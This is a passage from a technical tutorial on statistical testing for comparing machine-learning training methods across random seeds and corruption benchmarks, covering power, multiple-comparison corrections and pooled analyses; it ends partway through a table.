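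The smallest possible p-value is lower for unpaired runs than for paired ones. The Mann–Whitney test, the rank test for two separate lists of scores, considers every way of dividing the runs between the two methods. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) reports this value in 13 of 16 comparisons with five seeds per method, because every run of its method beat every run of the baseline. The smallest p-value is 0.1 with three runs per method and 0.029 with four. The test can reach lower p-values because it makes a stronger assumption, that all the runs are independent and interchangeable if the methods are equally good. Runs that share initial weights may not satisfy this assumption.

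All these limits apply to a single comparison, and correcting for tests on many corruption types raises the number of seeds required.

### Why the t-test can reject with three seeds

Unlike the sign-flip test, the paired t-test can give a small p-value with only three seeds. It then has two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.30 at the two-sided 5% level. Gains of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points give $t = 19.1$ and $p = 0.003$, while the sign-flip p-value is 0.25. The t-test p-value is smaller because the test assumes normally distributed differences, and three draws from a normal distribution centred on zero will rarely be so close together and so far from zero.

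Three paired gains can all be positive without their mean being significantly different from zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of language models, reports gains of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The smallest differs so much from the other two that $t$ is only 2.18 and the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

The small p-value for 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 depends on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. Suppose training settles into one of two states, so that the paired difference is close to +1 point half the time and close to −1 point otherwise, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.1 around each value. The true gain is zero. In a quarter of experiments all three differences have the same sign, and the t-test then almost always rejects because the differences are so close together. Its false positive rate is therefore about 25%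 instead of 5%. The sign-flip test never rejects at 0.05 because its smallest possible p-value is 0.25, which is also the probability that all three differences have the same sign by chance.

Three differences near +1 look like draws from a narrow normal distribution around +1, so no normality check could detect a problem. Separate clusters of outcomes do occur in practice. On one task, four of Nugent and Deng's five runs had worst-case errors between 19 and 28 degrees, and the fifth had 44. When they trained fifteen more, two had errors above 40 degrees. A t-test with three seeds can be valid, but the evidence for normality must come from elsewhere, such as many earlier runs of similar networks.

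Bootstrap intervals are unreliable with so few seeds. The method repeatedly resamples the observed paired differences and records the mean. If all three differences are positive, every resampled mean is positive, so the interval must exclude zero. Under the null hypothesis, three differences distributed symmetrically around zero share a sign a quarter of the time, so the false positive rate is at least 25%. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured the rate for an unpaired version by repeatedly splitting runs of a single algorithm into two groups. The rate was about 10% with five runs per group, and the paper advises against using the method with fewer than 20 per group.

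### Interval widths and the uncertain SD

A 95% confidence interval for the gain is the average paired difference plus or minus $t_{n-1}/\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation (SD) of the differences, where $t_{n-1}$ is the critical value. This SD is itself an estimate, so the last column gives a 95% range for the true SD as a multiple of the observed one, assuming normal data.

| Seeds | Critical value | Half-width, in observed SDs | True SD / observed SD |
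|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.46 |

If the paired differences have an observed SD of 0.4 points, the interval is the average gain plus or minus 0.99 points with three seeds, 0.50 with five, 0.29 with ten and 0.19 with twenty. Going from three seeds to five halves the width, mostly because the critical value falls.

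The "±" in a results table is often much smaller than the half-width of a 95% interval. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses it for the SD over three seeds everywhere outside the statistical analysis. The half-width of a 95% interval for one method's mean is 2.48 times that SD.

With three seeds, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed SD. The observed SD is also too low on average, by 11% with three seeds and 6% with five. The t-test's critical values allow for this uncertainty, but using the observed SD to plan a larger experiment does not.

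### How many seeds a given gain requires

Suppose both methods' scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds and researchers train $n$ separate runs of each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level declares a gain when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain is $\delta$, the observed difference varies around $\delta$, and 80% of the time it is above the point 0.84 standard errors below $\delta$. For 80% power, that point must coincide with the threshold, so $\delta$ must equal $1.96 + 0.84$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

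$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds per method. This treats $\sigma$ as known. The t-test has to estimate it, which costs about one more seed per method ($1.96^2/4 \approx 0.96$).

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 points and the smallest gain worth detecting is also 0.5 points, the formula gives 15.7, and the correction raises it to 16.7. Researchers would need 17 seeds per method, or 34 training runs in total. Detecting a gain of one point would take 5 seeds per method, and detecting a quarter of a point would take 64, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed.

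For paired runs, the standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of the paired differences takes the place of $\sigma$:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} + 2$$

The approximation is too optimistic for three pairs. It puts the smallest gain detectable with 80% power at 2.8 standard deviations, but Daga and Ramu put it at about 3.3. With their typical SD of 1.2 points, a gain of 3.3 standard deviations is about four accuracy points.

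The number of seeds required also depends on which score is compared. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applied the paired formula, without the correction, to small game-playing agents. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. Detecting the same gap in a yes/no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from randomness in the evaluation episodes.

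The standard deviation (SD) has to come from earlier retraining experiments or a pilot, and a small pilot often leads to too few runs in the main experiment. Colas and colleagues give an example of a one-sided test that needs 17 runs per method. If a five-run pilot underestimates the SD by 40%, a fairly ordinary error, the calculation gives 7. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) tests the whole procedure on 1,000 trained CIFAR-10 networks, using a related formula for showing that two methods are equivalent. With five pilot runs per method and a target of 80% power, the achieved power was 60% to 66%. Replacing the pilot's variance with an upper confidence bound raised this to 78% to 80% but required about 50% more training runs in total.

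### A non-significant result is not evidence of no gain

In the example with $\sigma$ and $\delta$ both at 0.5 points, an unpaired t-test with three seeds per method has about 16% power, so about 84% of such experiments would fail to detect the real half-point gain. If the method had no effect, about 95% would give a non-significant result. A non-significant result therefore does little to distinguish the two cases.

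Nugent and Deng trained networks on deliberately difficult computer-generated scenes. On one task, five seeds were too few to show a significant difference between their method and three of the four baselines, with p-values between 0.056 and 0.15. They estimated the power at only 0.3 and ran a separate replication with fifteen seeds. All four p-values were then 0.002 or lower, although the estimated effect had hardly changed. Ordinary training had 1.63 times the worst-case error of their method in the first experiment and 1.62 times in the second.

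A claim that two methods perform equally well needs an equivalence test. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, then check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Three seeds are rarely enough for this test. Knopov and Shvai compared two optimisers, and separately two activation functions, using ten matched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks for each comparison. With all ten pairs, both comparisons passed the test for equivalence to within one percentage point of accuracy. When they repeated the tests on every subset of three pairs, only 3% to 7% of the subsets passed.

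An experiment with three seeds can still rule out a very large effect, and *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) interprets its own null results this way. The confidence interval shows which effect sizes are ruled out. For the three gains of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, it excludes anything above 0.069, but that is about three times the average gain.

### Why significant gains from small experiments are too large

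Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the gain. With three seeds per method and an estimated SD of 0.5 points, an unpaired t-test requires an observed difference of at least 1.13 points for significance. If the true gain is 0.5 points, that is more than twice its size. Smaller differences can reach significance when the estimated SD happens to be too low, but selecting significant results still favours overestimates.

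| Seeds per method | Power for a true gain of 0.5 | Average observed gain when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.65 |
| 17 | 81% | 0.56 |

The average over all experiments is still 0.5 points. The bias arises from selecting significant results, for example when non-significant ones don't get published. A reader who sees only published gains from three seeds should therefore expect a replication to find a smaller gain. Using a published gain of 0.98 as $\delta$ also leads to planning about 5 seeds per method instead of 17.

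When the true gain is zero, any observed gain is error. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, with the same settings, in a simulated running task. The average scores seemed clearly different, and Welch's t-test gave $p = 0.031$.

### Adding seeds until p < 0.05

Adding seeds only when the first test is not significant raises the false positive rate. A researcher who gets $p = 0.08$ from five seeds might train five more and test all ten, but would stop after getting $p = 0.04$. A false positive at the first test therefore stands, while every other experiment has a second chance of producing one. If the SD were known, testing at the 0.05 level after five seeds and again after ten would give a combined false positive rate of 8.3%. Testing after every five seeds up to 25 would raise it to about 14%. With no limit on the number of seeds, the p-value would eventually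 fall below 0.05 even if the methods were equally good.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of seeds in advance. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) used seven seeds because that was the compute budget. The paper does not claim that seven gave adequate power, but a number set before the results cannot bias the test. Researchers can also plan two tests from the start and use a stricter threshold for both. With equal batches of seeds, a threshold of about 0.029 for each test keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%.

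If the first result has already prompted more training, researchers can test the new seeds as a separate experiment. Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving pilot runs out of the final test for this reason. Nugent and Deng likewise tested their fifteen-seed replication separately. Running a second experiment whenever the first is not significant can still raise the false positive rate to almost 10%, but this hardly matters for p-values of 0.002. Reveron-Fonseca added one comparison after looking at partial results and labelled it exploratory, without judging its significance.

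### One-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only results in favour of the new method as extreme. If the observed difference is a gain, this halves the p-value of a symmetric test such as the t-test or the sign-flip test. The smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give becomes $1/2^n$, which is 0.125 with three seeds and 0.031 with five, so five wins out of five are significant at the 0.05 level. For the t-test with three seeds, the critical value falls from 4.30 to 2.92. In the power formula, 1.645 replaces 1.96, which reduces the number of seeds needed in the worked example from 17 per method to 14.

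A one-sided test is defensible because "more robust" is a claim about direction, but it cannot show that the new method is worse, and training methods can reduce accuracy on some corruptions. The direction must also be fixed in advance, because a researcher who picks it after seeing which method is ahead raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, and readers usually can't check when the choice was made. The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends two-sided tests unless the researchers had a strong reason for a direction and committed to it beforehand.

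Much of the one-sided test's advantage at 0.05 comes from a higher rate of false claims of improvement. When the methods are equally good, the new one wrongly comes out as significantly better 5% of the time under the one-sided test, compared with 2.5% under a two-sided test at 0.05. Lowering the one-sided threshold to 0.025 reduces the rate to 2.5%, but five wins out of five are then no longer significant.

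## Corrections for testing many corruptions

A results table with 15 corruption types can lead researchers to run 15 tests, one per type. If a new method has no effect on any type and the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives at the 0.05 level is $0.95^{15} = 0.46$, so the chance of at least one is 54%. The probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

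Corruption tests are dependent because they share trained networks and photographs. The family-wise error rate would be 5% if all 15 tests always had the same result, and 75% if false positives never occurred together. The average number of false positives is 0.75 per experiment in every case, but positive correlation concentrates them in fewer experiments. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the tests in a given benchmark depend on each other, so a correction that works under any dependence is useful.

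### Bonferroni's bound

Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of tests. With $m$ tests and a target rate $\alpha$, it declares a gain only where the p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Let $m_0$ be the number of tests whose null hypothesis is true. Only these can give false positives, so

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \;\le\; \sum_{i\,:\,\text{null true}} P\!\left(p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \;\le\; m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha$$

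The first step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second holds because a valid p-value, by definition, falls below any threshold $x$ with probability at most $x$ when there is no true gain.

The proof of the Bonferroni correction does not assume that the tests are independent. It bounds the family-wise error rate by the sum of the tests' individual false positive rates. When false positives tend to occur together, this sum counts the same experiments several times and overstates the true rate, so the correction is still valid but conservative. For 15 tests, the threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033. If no method has any effect, the family-wise error rate is 4.9% when the tests are independent and 0.33% when they always agree.

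The Šidák threshold is slightly higher than Bonferroni's and is exact for independent tests. For 15 tests, it is 0.00341 instead of 0.00333. Hemerik warns that it can give too many false positives when p-values are negatively correlated, and the gain is too small to justify an extra assumption about dependence between the tests.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on five p-values

Two other corrections use the same p-values but reject more hypotheses. In an invented example, a new method gains on all five corruption types tested, with the two-sided p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest.

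| Corruption type | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Motion blur | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Fog | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Brightness | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni declares a gain on Gaussian noise only.

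Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and the Bonferroni threshold, 0.05/5. Since 0.004 is below 0.010, it declares a gain on Gaussian noise. Four hypotheses remain, so the threshold rises to 0.05/4, and the method declares a second gain because 0.011 is below 0.0125. The next p-value, 0.032 for fog, is above the threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The method stops there and declares no further gains, whatever the remaining p-values are.

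Holm controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, just as Bonferroni does. By Bonferroni's bound, all $m_0$ true null hypotheses have p-values above $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When they do, Holm rejects none of them, because its threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$ as long as all $m_0$ remain unrejected. Holm also declares every gain that Bonferroni declares and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for a list of p-values.

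The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts from the largest p-value instead of the smallest. It finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, $i\alpha/m$ for the $i$-th smallest, and counts a gain on that corruption and on every corruption with a smaller p-value. Brightness, at 0.30, is above its threshold of 0.05, but JPEG compression, at 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.04. The method therefore finds four gains, including fog, although fog's p-value is above its own threshold.

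The extra gains come with a weaker guarantee. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the declared gains, with the share counted as zero when no gains are declared. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence, such as one-sided tests on positively correlated normal averages with known variances. For arbitrary dependence, researchers must divide the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For five tests the divisor is 2.28, and only the gain on Gaussian noise remains significant.

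The guarantee also holds only on average over many experiments. When lucky training runs raise scores on every corruption type at once, most experiments will contain no false gains and a few will contain many. A reader therefore can't assume that about 5% of a particular list of twelve corruptions with reported gains is wrong.

Researchers can also report adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by $m$. Holm multiplies the smallest by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Here Holm gives adjusted values of 0.020, 0.044, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.30.

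### What the correction costs in seeds

With $n$ seeds, the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests cannot give a two-sided p-value below $2/2^n$. Getting below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 takes at least ten seeds, because the smallest possible p-value with nine is 0.0039. Holm's first step uses the same threshold, so it also needs at least ten.

The t-test can reject with fewer seeds, but only for very large or very consistent gains.

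| Seeds | Smallest Wilcoxon p-value, times 15 | Critical t at 0.05/15 | Average gain needed, in observed SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 1 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 6.25 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 5.25 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 3.95 | 1.2 |

Without correction, three seeds require an average gain of 2.5 standard deviations and five require 1.2.

Bonferroni correction is guaranteed to control false positives only if the individual p-values are valid, so a stricter threshold does not fix a test whose assumptions fail. In the earlier example where paired differences cluster near +1 and −1 point, the t-test with three seeds had a false positive rate of about 25% at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.05/15 the rate should be 0.33%, but it is still about 16%, because three differences on the same side of zero often give a $|t|$ above 17.3.

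With six seeds, Benjamini–Hochberg can find significant gains if they are widespread. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and the threshold reaches that level at the tenth smallest of the 15 p-values. The new method would have to win on all six seeds for at least ten corruption types.

### Flipping every corruption for a seed together

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence among the tests. The maximum-statistic method, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published in 1993, instead uses the dependence in the data. Its sign-flip form starts from the grid of paired differences, with corruption types as rows and seeds as columns.

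| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Seed 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.0 | 6.0 |
| Fog | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 2.6 |
| JPEG compression | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1.5 |

Each sign pattern flips whole columns, so flipping seed 2 changes the sign of its differences on noise, fog and JPEG compression together. This corresponds to swapping the labels "new" and "baseline" on one pair of trained networks. Flipping cells separately would destroy the correlation between corruption types.

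Six seeds give 64 patterns. For each one, we compute the absolute sum in every row and keep the largest. The adjusted p-value for noise is the share of patterns whose maximum is at least 6.0. Only the observed pattern and its mirror image reach that value, so the adjusted p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

We then remove noise, as in Holm's method, and repeat the calculation with the other two rows. The JPEG row cannot exceed 1.9 under any sign pattern, and the fog row reaches 2.6 only in the observed pattern and its mirror image, so fog's adjusted p-value is also 0.031. JPEG compression, tested last and alone, has a p-value of 8/64, or 0.125. We therefore find two significant gains with six seeds. Holm's method gives none on the same grid, because its smallest adjusted p-value is 3 × 0.031, or 0.094.

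In 22 of the 64 patterns, the largest row sum of the full grid is at least 2.6, mostly because of the large differences on noise. Without the second step, which removes noise, fog's adjusted p-value would be 22/64, or 0.34.

The smallest possible adjusted p-value is $2/2^n$ whether the grid has three rows, 15 or 75, because it depends on the number of sign patterns, which does not change when corruption types are added. Six seeds can therefore be enough for a full benchmark.

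Six seeds leave no margin, though. If one more sign pattern and its mirror image match or exceed the observed statistic, the adjusted p-value rises to 4/64, or 0.0625. This can happen when a corruption type has larger differences of mixed sign, because some other pattern will give those differences the same sign. Dividing each corruption type's mean by its standard error puts them all on a common scale, but it can also produce extreme values. If a corruption type has six differences of almost equal size, three positive and three negative, its $t$ is close to zero as observed but enormous in the pattern that aligns them. Researchers should choose the statistic before they see the results, and seven or eight seeds are much safer than six.

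The method requires seeds to be independent. Within each seed, flipping the signs of all the differences for corruption types with no true gain must leave their joint distribution unchanged. Hemerik proves that the family-wise error rate then stays at or below the target. An ordinary sign-flip test on the maximum over the true null hypotheses makes a false rejection at most 5% of the time, and including the other corruption types can only raise the maxima and make the test stricter.

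Hemerik's small example with car data shows the same advantage over Bonferroni. It tests whether fuel economy is related to each of ten other variables, using five car models and the 120 ways of ordering them. At a 10% error rate, the maximum-statistic method detects two relationships. Bonferroni and Holm cannot detect any, because their smallest adjusted p-value is 1/6. On a larger data set, Holm rejects 53 hypotheses and the maximum-statistic method rejects 74.

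### "Better on at least k of 15 corruptions"

Papers often count wins, as in "our method improves 11 of 15 corruption types". Counting the types with p < 0.05 exaggerates, since some of those results may be false positives. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a partial conjunction test, which asks whether at least $k$ of $m$ null hypotheses are false. With $p_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest p-value, its p-value is

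$$p^{k/m} = (m-k+1)\,p_{(k)}$$

The formula follows from Bonferroni's bound and a counting argument. If fewer than $k$ gains are real, we can choose a set of $m-k+1$ true null hypotheses. Only $k-1$ hypotheses lie outside this set, so if $k$ p-values are at or below some value $x$, at least one of them comes from a hypothesis in the set. By Bonferroni's bound, the probability that any p-value from the set is at or below $x$ is at most $(m-k+1)x$, however the p-values depend on one another.

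For the five p-values above, the test gives 0.020 for "at least one", 0.044 for "at least two" and 0.096 for "at least three", so the data support a claim of at least two improved corruption types. To find the largest $k$ they can claim this way, researchers must also reject the null hypothesis for every smaller $k$. That largest $k$ always equals the number of gains that are significant under Holm's method.

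Fewer seeds can be enough if $k$ is fixed in advance. For "better on all 15", the multiplier is 1, so the largest of the 15 p-values must be below 0.05 and every difference must be a gain. Six seeds are enough if the new method wins on every seed for every corruption type. Seven seeds can support "at least 13 of 15", eight can support "at least 10", and nine "at least 4", provided the method wins on every seed for that many types. The strongest claim needs the fewest seeds because it fails if any one test fails, so running more tests gives no extra chance of success.

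Dror and colleagues also describe a version based on Fisher's method, which combines the p-values by multiplying them. It is often more powerful but requires independent data sets. Each of their simulations included 100 comparisons, many of them correlated and none with a true difference. Counting p-values below 0.05 overstated the number of real differences in 94% of simulations, the Fisher version in 23% and the Bonferroni version in 4.6%. Dror and colleagues treat two data sets as dependent if they share examples or if one is a transformation of the other. The Fisher version is therefore unsuitable here, because every corruption type in a benchmark transforms the same photographs.

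The correction can considerably change how many significant differences a paper reports. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two systems that judge whether product reviews are positive, across 12 pairs of product categories. Ten of the 12 p-values were below 0.05, but with the Bonferroni correction the analysis supported a difference in only "at least 6" pairs. The p-values reflect variation across test reviews, not across training runs.

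### Comparing several methods

With several training methods, researchers often begin with Friedman's test of whether they are all equally good. It ranks the methods separately within each block, traditionally a data set, and averages each method's ranks. For $q$ methods, $n$ blocks and average ranks $\bar R_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12n}{q(q+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{q}\bar R_j^2 - \frac{q(q+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

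If there are no real differences, the average ranks should be close to $(q+1)/2$ and the statistic close to zero. In large samples, the statistic then follows a chi-squared distribution with $q-1$ degrees of freedom. The test assumes independent blocks. For a claim about training methods, the natural block is a seed, with each method's score averaged over corruption types.

Friedman's test can reject with very few seeds. If three methods finish in the same order on all three seeds, its exact p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. But the test does not identify which methods differ, and a sign-flip test on any one pair can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds.

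Researchers therefore follow a significant Friedman test with post-hoc tests on pairs of methods. A common one, the Nemenyi test, compares average ranks and corrects for the number of pairs. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, compared five classifiers on 30 data sets, which makes ten pairs. Nemenyi's procedure found four differences, Holm's found five, Shaffer's found six, and a more elaborate one by Bergmann and Hommel found eight. Shaffer's procedure found its six by using logical links between the hypotheses. For example, if methods A and B differ, C cannot equal both of them, so with three methods, one rejection leaves at most one true null hypothesis and the remaining tests need no further correction.

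All four procedures used p-values from average ranks, and Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against using those at all. The test compares methods A and B through

$$z = \frac{|\bar R_A - \bar R_B|}{\sqrt{q(q+1)/(6n)}}$$

Both the ranks and the denominator depend on the other methods in the study. In one example, A scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on ten others, and B does the reverse. Compared alone, the two are tied and the p-value is 1. Adding three methods that score between A and B on some data sets and outside that range on others changes the average ranks of A and B to 2 and 3.5, and the difference between them becomes significant.

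Adding other methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods, A and B. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with 20 data sets, the sign test detected B's advantage over A 94% of the time. After they added three methods much better than both, the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6% of the time. The difference in ranks between A and B was unchanged, but the variance in the test's formula was five times as large.

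Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs. Before correction, each p-value depends only on the two methods compared, but whether a difference is significant after correction can still depend on which other methods are included. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, compared time series classifiers on 108 data sets, using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. Replacing one classifier with another made the difference between two others significant, although the scores of those two had not changed.

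They see this as a reason to move away from such corrections and propose a table of pairwise results that other methods cannot affect. Such a table has no family-wise guarantee, so a reader who picks out its smallest p-values again faces the 54% chance of at least one false alarm. If researchers fix the list of methods before seeing any results, they cannot choose competitors to change a result, and Holm's guarantee still holds. The number of comparisons also stays small, because a new method usually needs to be compared only with the baselines, not the baselines with each other.

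### Which tests belong in the family

Researchers have to judge which tests belong in the family, the set of tests corrected together, because no theorem determines it. A correction protects only against false positives among the tests in the family, so it should contain every test that the researchers would have presented as support for the same claim had it succeeded. If they would have announced a gain on fog alone or on blur alone, the family should include all 15 corruption types.

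Testing each severity separately turns 15 tests into 75, and the Wilcoxon test then needs 12 seeds to reach significance after Bonferroni correction. Averaging over severities first, as in the grid of paired differences, keeps the number at 15. Testing three new methods on 15 corruption types makes 45 tests, which need 11 seeds. Using several metrics also adds tests if researchers would report whichever of mCE, relative mCE and plain accuracy was significant, because they then have three chances to find a significant result.

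One overall test, fixed in advance, needs no correction across corruption types, because the correction depends on the number of tests and not on the number of measurements in each. The researchers average each seed's paired differences over all 15 types and test the resulting $n$ numbers once. If the average gain is zero, a valid test of it has a 5% chance of a false positive, whether the average covers 15 corruptions or 75. Correlation between corruption types doesn't invalidate the test, because the variation in the averages from seed to seed already includes its effect. The test can be significant with six seeds.

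This works only if the researchers chose the score beforehand. If they try plain accuracy because mCE gave $p = 0.08$, they are running a second test. They can name both scores in advance and test each at 0.025, but the sign-flip test then needs at least seven seeds to reach significance.

Researchers who also want to know which corruption types improved can test the overall average first and, only if it is significant, apply Holm to the 15 types at the full 0.05 level. The family-wise error rate for all 16 tests remains at most 5%. If the true average gain is zero, a false positive can occur only when the overall test is significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the true average gain is not zero, the overall test cannot give a false positive, and Holm keeps the family-wise error rate for the 15 types at or below 5%.

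Two papers from 2026 state their families of comparisons and use exact tests, though neither studies corruption benchmarks. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) trains image classifiers that choose which pictures to have labelled, with an added training penalty that adjusts its own strength. An early study used six seeds and seven comparisons of accuracy. After Holm's correction, five of the seven t-tests were significant, but no exact sign-flip test could be, because even six wins out of six gave an adjusted p-value of 7 × 0.031, or 0.22. Alqithami calls this a limit of resolution and not evidence that the effects are absent. With six seeds, even a Holm family of two comparisons is too large, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 0.06.

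In a later study, Alqithami chose ten new seeds and a family of six comparisons, covering two network architectures, before running it. The penalty raised accuracy by 1.74 points on one architecture and 1.83 on the other, with a gain on every seed, and both adjusted sign-flip p-values were 0.012. A smaller gain of 0.40 points over a preset schedule was significant at the 5% level judged by its 95% interval alone (0.07 to 0.72), but not after adjustment, with p-values of 0.065 from the t-test and 0.082 from the sign-flip test.

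Alqithami also ran three follow-up studies after seeing earlier results, and treated each as its own family of two comparisons. Alqithami says that these separate corrections do not control the error rate for the whole programme. If each of several families has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across the paper can be much higher than 5%.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* compares two versions of a charging controller with seven seeds, using a Wilcoxon test for each of four performance measures in each of six traffic scenarios. In one scenario, three measures were worse under the newer version, with uncorrected p-values of 0.031, 0.031 and 0.047. None was significant after Holm's correction, because the first threshold for 24 tests was 0.05/24, or 0.0021. Correcting for a wider family of 36 tests led to the same conclusion.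 But the smallest p-value the test can give with seven seeds is about 0.016, so no result could have been significant after either correction. For a result to be able to reach significance under Holm's correction, a family can have at most three tests with seven seeds, six with eight seeds, and 25 with ten seeds.

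## Which results count as independent: images, corruptions or seeds

Testing 15 corruption types with three seeds gives 45 paired differences. Some researchers put all of them into a single Wilcoxon test or t-test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value from this pooled test is usually too small, because the test treats the differences as 45 independent observations when they come from only three pairs of trained networks.

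### The gain as a sum of effects

We can write each paired difference as a sum of four parts:

$$d_{cs} = \mu + a_c + b_s + e_{cs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall gain. The corruption effect $a_c$ is how much more the new method gains on type $c$ than on average. The seed effect $b_s$ is a shift shared by all corruption types for one pair of training runs. The remainder $e_{cs}$ covers everything else, including both effects such as one pair of networks being unusually good at fog and the noise from testing on a limited number of photographs. With one difference per cell, no analysis can separate the two. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across benchmarks and languages, leaves out its three-way interaction for this reason.

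Suppose the effects are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_C$, $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_{CS}$. The average over $C$ corruption types and $S$ seeds is

$$\bar d = \mu + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c a_c + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s b_s + \frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c,s} e_{cs}$$

Each seed effect occurs in all $C$ cells of its column, so averaging over corruption types leaves it unchanged. The variances of independent terms add up:

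$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{CS}^2}{CS}$$

If the claim concerns only the listed corruption types, $\mu$ is defined as the average gain on those types, so the corruption effects sum to zero and the first term disappears. Whether or not the claim is limited this way, the middle term does not depend on $C$, so adding corruption types never reduces the uncertainty due to seeds.

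If the standard deviations are 2 points for corruption effects, 1 for seed effects and 1 for the remainder, then with 15 corruption types and three seeds, the standard error of the average gain over these 15 types is $\sqrt{1/3 + 1/45} = 0.60$ points. For corruptions in general, it is $\sqrt{4/15 + 1/3 + 1/45} = 0.79$ points. A pooled test assumes 45 independent draws with variance $4+1+1$, which gives $\sqrt{6/45} = 0.37$ points.

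| Corruption types | Seeds | Standard error, pooled | Correct, listed types only | Correct, corruptions in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 75 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

With 15 types and three seeds, the pooled test's false positive rate for the listed types is roughly 23% instead of 5%. With 75 types it is about 58%, because adding types keeps lowering the pooled standard error but hardly changes the correct one.

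For a claim about the listed corruption types, the pooled standard error is too small only when $\sigma_C$, the standard deviation of gains between types, is less than $\sqrt{C-1}$ times $\sigma_S$, the standard deviation between seeds. For 15 types, that factor is about 3.7. When $\sigma_C$ is above this threshold, the pooled test is conservative because it counts differences between types as noise.

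The invented grid from the beginning, with four corruption types and three seeds, had an average gain of 0.55 points. The result of a t-test on it depends on what counts as one observation.

| One observation is | Number | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single cell | 12 | 0.28 | 1.98 | 0.07 |
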